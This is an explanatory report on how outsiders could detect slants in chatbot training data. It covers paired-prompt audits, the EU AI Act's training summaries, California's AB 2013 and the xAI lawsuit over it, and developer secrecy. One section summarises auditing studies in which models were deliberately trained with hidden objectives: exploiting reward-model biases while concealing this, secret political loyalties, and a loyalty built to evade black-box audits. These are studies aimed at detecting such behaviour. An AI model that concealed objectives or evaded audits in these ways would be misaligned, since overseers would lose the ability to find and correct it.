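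Estimating the mix of text used to build a model's tokenizer is one of the few ways to detect an omission without seeing the corpus. Hayase and colleagues estimated that Chinese, Arabic and Hindi each made up 0.0 per cent of the text used to build the tokenizer for Meta's first Llama model. But a developer may build the tokenizer from different text than it uses to train the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23.1 per cent of the tokenizer's text, while Meta reported 4.5 per cent for the model's training data. They suspect that the two datasets differed.

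*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to infer from a tokenizer whether its builders used a particular dataset. Estimates of the language mix cannot show who wrote the text. Two corpora could contain the same share of Hindi even if government offices wrote most of it in one and their critics wrote most of it in the other.

### Measuring a bias with paired prompts

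A paired-prompt audit measures a model's bias directly. The auditor writes many pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect and compares the answers, using blind rating and control questions. Waight and colleagues, for example, asked chatbots the same questions in Chinese and English.

In the dam example, an auditor could ask about 100 dams twice each, describing the dam once as built by a ministry and once as built by a private company. Suppose 20 of the answers about ministry dams mention people who lost their homes, and 45 of the answers about company dams do. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

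An outsider measuring how differently a model treats two groups may gain more from additional queries than from access to the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers, in which the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The number of queries and the computing capacity of the auditor's tool mattered more than internal access. Internal access was decisive in a separate test, where the auditor had to spot developers who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Chatbots are far more complicated than these classifiers, so these results are only a rough guide to auditing them.

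Measuring the difference in the answers about dams does not show where it came from. The source could be pretraining text, post-training, hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation, or pages that the chatbot finds online. If private dams do displace more people, the difference might not even be a bias.

### Using an open model as a stand-in

To look for the source of a slant, a researcher can give the same paired prompts to a model with open training data, such as Olmo. If Olmo shows the same slant, the researcher can trace it through Olmo's data and retrain a small model without the suspected documents.

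This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, since public corpora overlap heavily in facts and political content. But the same slant can have different causes in two models. A commercial developer may have licensed newspapers that Olmo's developers never had, filtered the web differently, or introduced the slant in post-training. Which training documents influence an answer also depends on the model, as Grosse and colleagues found when they compared models of different sizes.

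An open model used as a stand-in can show that a body of text can produce a slant, but showing that the text did so in the commercial model would require that model's corpus. Testing several open models trained on different corpora would strengthen the hypothesis, particularly if the slant appeared only in those trained on the suspected text.

### What access to the training data adds

Marks and colleagues tested how much access helps auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, and other teams tried to discover it. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains, the model had learned to exploit invented biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training. It had also learned not to admit this. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the parameters and training data found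 the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

The result supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from the data and how much from the parameters. The teams may also have differed in skill. Because the biases were invented, outsiders had little chance of recognising them from answers alone. A familiar political slant may be easier to recognise.

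Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with AI agents in place of human teams. Agents can play many times without remembering the solution, so researchers can compare tools. A single agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The keys to winning were tools for examining the model's internals and a search of the training data by meaning. In one run, an agent used the internals to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic cautions that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

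Access to parameters helped less in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary chat. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. Instead, another model wrote varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that used the internals helped with some models and hurt with others. The benchmark did not test a search of the training data.

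In a small test in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had an AI read the training data, and it flagged planted examples of loyalty to a politician. Auditors who questioned the model missed this loyalty unless they already knew the politician's name.

### One slant, three investigators

Suppose people suspect that a chatbot plays down the harm caused by a ministry's dams.

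A user can ask the chatbot the paired questions to find out whether the gap exists, how large it is and whether it changes with the language. The user can also test whether the chatbot completes distinctive sentences from the ministry's press releases. If it does, the ministry's wording was probably in the training data. The user can't tell whether that wording caused the gap, or whether villagers' accounts are missing from the training data, because a model that never mentions the lost homes may have trained on hundreds of articles about them.

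If the model's parameters are public, a researcher can check whether the gap existed before post-training, as long as the developer released both the pretrained and the finished model. The researcher can also run dataset inference on the ministry's archive if there are articles of the same kind and date that the model was not trained on. Fine-tuning the model on villagers' accounts would show whether such text can close the gap, but not whether a lack of it caused the gap, because the same fine-tuning might also correct a slant from post-training.

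An inspector with the corpus can count the 400 articles from the ministry and the three from villagers, and find other newspapers' reprints. An inspector who also has the raw crawl can check whether a filter removed posts from a villagers' forum. With the parameters as well, the inspector can rank the articles by influence, then retrain small models without the ministry's coverage or with more from the villagers. If the slant shrinks, that is direct evidence that the mix of articles causes it, at least in a small model. The inspector would have to visit the villagers to learn about accounts that nobody put online.

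## What do developers disclose, and would it reveal a bias?

Few outsiders get the access needed to inspect a commercial model, so most depend on what developers publish about their training data. The European Union's AI Act now requires a public summary of the training content of each general-purpose model, and California's AB 2013 requires similar documentation for generative AI systems offered to Californians.

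### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must use. The form covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and open-source developers must fill it in too. It doesn't cover pages that a chatbot looks up while answering, unless the model learns from them.

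| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| All text | One of three size ranges (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more), the types of content and the languages |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, with a link, and a general description of the others |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
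| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Processing | How the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content |

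The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The office can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

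One of the Commission's five aims for the summary is to help companies that build products on a model assess how diverse its data are and guard against discrimination. The form is poorly suited to this aim. It does not require the exact mix of sources, and its question about removing illegal content expressly excludes choices made to improve the model's abilities, such as quality filtering.

Concerns about copyright seem to have shaped the form more than concerns about bias. Developers have to give the least detail about licensed datasets because, the Commission reasons, the rightsholders already know about the licence. That makes sense for a publisher checking on its own articles. But a regulator learns only that the developer has licensed some text, which isn't enough to tell whether the model would describe a war differently if the developer had licensed other newspapers.

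The thresholds are also loose. The middle size range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. A public dataset counts as "large" only if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind used in training, so a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text does not have to name a dataset of 290 billion tokens. Wikipedia makes up a tiny share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix and would fall far below the threshold. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures on size, composition and origin.

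### California's twelve items

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve things a developer must publish on its website. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and type of data points, how the data serve the system's purpose, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

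The ninth item covers whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. Neither law contains a more direct question about filters. A developer could answer that it removed low-quality text to improve performance, without saying what it counted as low quality.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the law doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be or require developers to report on bias or measures against it. The law also has no penalty of its own, so to enforce it the state would probably sue under its general unfair competition law.

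xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025. (It has since become SpaceXAI.) The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that publishing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), faults the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

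xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the temporary suspension, but the court's reasoning could affect many other laws, because it may settle how strictly judges should examine such rules:

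- xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason for the law and a close fit between the two.
- The lower court used an intermediate test.
- California wants the most lenient test, which courts apply to factual and uncontroversial information about products.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine safety disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the lawsuit, thought xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

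California told the court that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information would end. The law is easier to defend if it requires little detail, because vague summaries give away no trade secrets, but the public would learn very little about bias from them. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general disclosures, and that xAI's trade-secret claim would be much weaker if the state accepted those as sufficient.

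OpenAI's California disclosure is so general that nearly every large developer could write the same one. According to Popular AI, it covers the company's systems as a group and sorts their data into broad sources, such as public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

### The summary for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 follows the European form and is dated 23 July 2026. Anthropic trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, with some of the data collected as late as July 2026.

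Common Crawl is the only training dataset Anthropic names. Anthropic also used specialised datasets from the platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed text and images, private third-party datasets "covering diverse domains and content types", and text from "acquired physical texts".

**Languages.** The company writes that it deliberately included a diverse range of languages. It gives English, Chinese, French and Spanish as examples with many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean as examples with lower volumes. It doesn't state each language's share of the data.

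Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. It obeys robots.txt files "where appropriate" and doesn't access pages behind paywalls or passwords. In the form's field for a list of domain names, Anthropic instead describes kinds of site: technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document sharing and mathematics. It adds that the crawled sites include .com, .org and .net addresses, and sites from various countries. The description doesn't mention news sites, but the crawler may still have collected pages from them.

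Anthropic trained on chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it or sent feedback. It may also have used data from employees' work with internal models.

The company used synthetic text and images generated by language models, speech-to-text models and models that handle images. Some were its own unreleased models, but it names none of them and does not say how much data they generated.

**Filtering.** Anthropic uses "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" to remove illegal content. It left blank the optional box for other information about data processing, so its disclosure doesn't cover filters for quality, language or duplicates.

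OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, states that its disclosures about types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions if the contents would be identical. The categories are so broad that the contents could easily be identical even if the developer had greatly changed the balance of the data. Someone who noticed a new slant in a later release therefore couldn't use such a summary to check whether the data had changed.

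### How the summaries score

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe its method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In its assessment, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Lab gives Anthropic's summary 56 per cent for transparency, a C, and 49 per cent for usefulness, a D+. The part on crawled pages scores lowest for usefulness, at 24 per cent. The Lab objects that Anthropic describes the crawled content in too little detail and doesn't name the models that produced synthetic data or list the services that supplied user data.

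The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+. Apertus, a Swiss model with open training data, gets an A and an A+, so a developer willing to provide the details can do well on the form.

These grades measure how well a developer answers the Commission's questions, and a good grade doesn't mean that outsiders could find a bias. The Lab gave Anthropic 90 per cent for transparency on data processing, although the form has no question about how developers select text for quality and the company wrote nothing about it there.

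Enforcement seems to have persuaded more companies to publish summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, all three companies had published some summaries. The Lab had found 80 summaries by then and counted 46 models that still lacked one.

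The summaries' content improved less. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no company had listed the specific websites it crawled, even though the form asks for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl also did not say which release they used. Naming the release would give away little and help outsiders a lot, because Common Crawl publishes each one. Anyone could then check whether a newspaper's pages were in the raw text, though not whether they survived the developer's filters.

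### Could anyone find the slant?

A summary helps explain a bias only if it reveals the choices that decide whose text the model learns from and how much of it. The table compares what readers can find out about six such choices from Anthropic's summary and from Olmo 3's published data.

| Choice | Claude Opus 5 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each source | Unknown | Anyone can count it |
| Share of each language | Unknown, with seven languages named as examples | Anyone can count it, and the main web collection kept only pages classified as English |
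| Filter rules | General methods for removing illegal content, nothing on quality | Published, with the number of documents left after the main steps |
| Repeated data | Unknown | The best web pages appear up to seven times |
| Synthetic text | Used, in unknown amounts, from unnamed models | Anyone can read it with the rest of the training text |
| Preference data | Used, with no information about who wrote it or by what instructions | Anyone can read the pairs of answers, though not always the reasons for preferring one |

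None of the six can be recovered in full for Claude Opus 5. Other documents sometimes add a little detail. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's description of the earlier Claude 4 models, which mentions data from labelling services and paid contractors. The people who write or rank answers for a developer, and the instructions they receive, can influence how a model treats a disputed subject. The Opus 5 summary mentions preference data only as one of several types of content.

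In the dam example, suppose that a developer doubles the weight of the ministry's articles, licenses the archive of a state news agency and drops the villagers' forum because a classifier rates it as poor writing. The model's answers about the dam might change completely. But if the developer's summary resembled Anthropic's, it could leave every entry unchanged, because it would still have more than 10 trillion tokens of text, use Common Crawl and hold licences for text.

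Full compliance would help reveal some biases more than others. If the published domains included a country's state news agency but none of its independent newspapers, that would strongly suggest an omission. The absence of a small site such as the villagers' forum would mean much less, because it would probably fall outside the top 10 per cent even if the developer had crawled it. The list also leaves out pages the developer got from Common Crawl. It ranks sites by the amount of text crawled, so it wouldn't show which ones the developer later repeated or discarded.

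Waight and colleagues found official Chinese text in a public corpus by comparing wording. A list of domains would do little to expose this text, because most of it was on sites not known as government or news outlets. Anyone can run the same search on Olmo 3's training data, and can also rerun the filters on the raw crawl to see what they removed.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares policymakers' hopes for data summaries with the hopes behind nutrition labels. Unlike nutrition labels, the summaries tend to list types of data in no particular order and without quantities, and they describe some of the data only as "diverse".

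Developers voluntarily disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of large developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were among their most opaque on training data. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added questions on data acquisition and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also predates most of the European summaries of training data. A developer can score well on one of its questions while disclosing little. Anthropic scored 1 for stating how it acquires data, based on a passage that lists kinds of source but gives no amounts.

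### Reasons for secrecy

Developers' main argument against disclosure is that their data are trade secrets. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

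The trade-secret argument has some merit, because the Olmo team had to train many tiny models to find a good blend of topics, and a competitor that knew the blend could skip that work. But the argument is much stronger for withholding an exact recipe than for withholding broad proportions. Knowing that 2 per cent of a corpus is in Arabic, or that most of its text about a country comes from abroad, would save a competitor very little work. Open Future (2024), a group that campaigns for more openness, accepts that developers can't share all their data but argues that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket excuse when people have legitimate reasons to know.

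Copyright gives companies another reason not to disclose their training data. A list of crawled websites would be useful evidence for anyone planning to sue, and the Lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The risk of being sued is a weak objection to the European law, however, because one of the law's stated purposes is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. The risk still hinders research into bias, because a company that fears a lawsuit will withhold the list from everyone, including people who want to check which newspapers are missing.

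Privacy is a good reason not to publish the training text itself, especially when it includes conversations with users, and neither law requires developers to publish it. But counts of documents by language, country or type of source would rarely identify anyone. Open Future says privacy is also a reason for more transparency, since people can't object to the use of their data if they don't know about it.

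Disclosure could also help people who want to manipulate models. A government that knew a developer's exact filter rules and favourite sites could write articles that pass the filters and place them where they would have the most influence. This is a reasonable argument for withholding precise filter settings, but a weaker one for hiding data proportions, because state media already reach public corpora without inside knowledge. Secrecy also makes successful manipulation harder for researchers to detect. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers argued in a brief to the Ninth Circuit that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data.

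### Confidential inspection

Developers could give the details to an inspector without publishing them. Sokhansanj describes laws that send disclosures to regulators and limit what becomes public. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced models, lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

The AI Act also requires confidential disclosure. Under Article 53(1)(a), many developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI says this documentation should cover, where applicable, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered its data, and its methods for detecting identifiable biases. This information is far closer to what a bias investigator needs than anything on the public form.

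With documents alone, the AI Office would still have to rely on the developer's account. An inspector with access to the corpus could check that account, then publish the proportions and the method without releasing any articles or the full recipe.

The public would have to trust the inspector, since nobody outside could repeat the count. That is a serious drawback if the inspector works for the government that the suspected slant favours. Letting several independent teams inspect the data would reduce the problem, as would letting people outside government propose the questions. The villagers, for instance, might ask about the name of their drowned village, which an inspector working from the ministry's articles might not think to search for.
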